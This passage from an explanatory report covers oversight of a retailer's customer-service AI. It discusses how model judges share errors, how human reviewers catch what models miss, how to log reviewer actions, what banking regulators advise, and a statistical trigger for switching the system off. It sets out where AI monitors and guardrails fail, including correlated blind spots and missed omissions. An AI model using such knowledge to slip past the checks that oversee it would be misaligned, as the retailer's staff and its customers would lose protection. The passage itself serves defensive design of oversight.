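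Gorbett and colleagues found only a small benefit from mixing model families. With one of their methods, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered more than whether the families were mixed. Using a different type of checker may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, the small verifier described earlier.

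Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%, depending on the task. Some models were too strict and others too lenient. The overlap between two checkers' errors evidently depends on the task, so the retailer should measure it. It could give 200 replies known to be wrong to the guardrail and to its staff separately, and count how many both miss. About 6 would suggest that the misses are unrelated, while a number close to 20 would mean that the staff miss nearly everything the guardrail misses.

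People may be a more independent check than another model. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to tell real images from synthetic ones that could serve as legal evidence. Any two models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, but people's results correlated with a model's at only 0.26 to 0.34. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that model judges are especially poor at noticing what a clinical note leaves out. It cites an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions in AI-drafted messages about as often as they caught factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. The retailer could therefore ask its staff to look mainly for what a reply leaves out.

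### Escalation, logs and the off switch

Some errors will get past every layer, and the retailer may first hear of them from a customer. The retailer then has to find out who else received the same false promise. McKinsey describes guardrails that log each check and correction, and recommends that a person review flagged or ambiguous cases. AWS suggests matching the response to the problem, from adding a disclaimer to having a person do a full review. Both companies sell AI services, and neither gives evidence of how many errors these procedures prevent.

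A useful log also records what the reviewers did. Lonkar proposes separating errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct outputs the reviewer changed unnecessarily, and cases the reviewer passed on unresolved. If the retailer also stores the model and policy file versions with each reply, an employee who receives a complaint about a 60-day promise can search for similar replies, write to the affected customers, and see which layer failed. The retailer can then add the faulty reply to the evaluation set, so that the next version of the system has to handle that case correctly.

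NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations document how they track and respond to incidents. It also recommends that they assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that does not perform as intended.

Bank supervisors have long dealt with models whose failures can be expensive. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, recommends continuous monitoring, procedures for responding to problems, and "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. It also advises banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, but it says banks should decide on suitable controls for such systems themselves.

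Other supervisors cover these systems directly. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, has published a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in customer service. Its topics include human control, performance monitoring, operational resilience and records that auditors can check. The umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Singapore's financial regulator adopted guidelines in October 2026 that apply to all forms of AI. The requirements on oversight start in October 2027 and those on controls over a system's life cycle start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

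An ordinary retailer is not subject to these banking rules, but it can decide in advance when to switch its system off. It could use the monthly sample of 300 unflagged replies as the trigger. The sample contains three or more errors only about 3% of the time when everything works normally, but about 94% of the time when the guardrail has stopped working. The retailer could therefore tell the supervisor to stop automatic sending whenever the sample contains three or more errors, without waiting for a manager's approval or an explanation of the cause. Staff would then answer customers from fixed templates until someone had found the fault and the system had passed its tests again.
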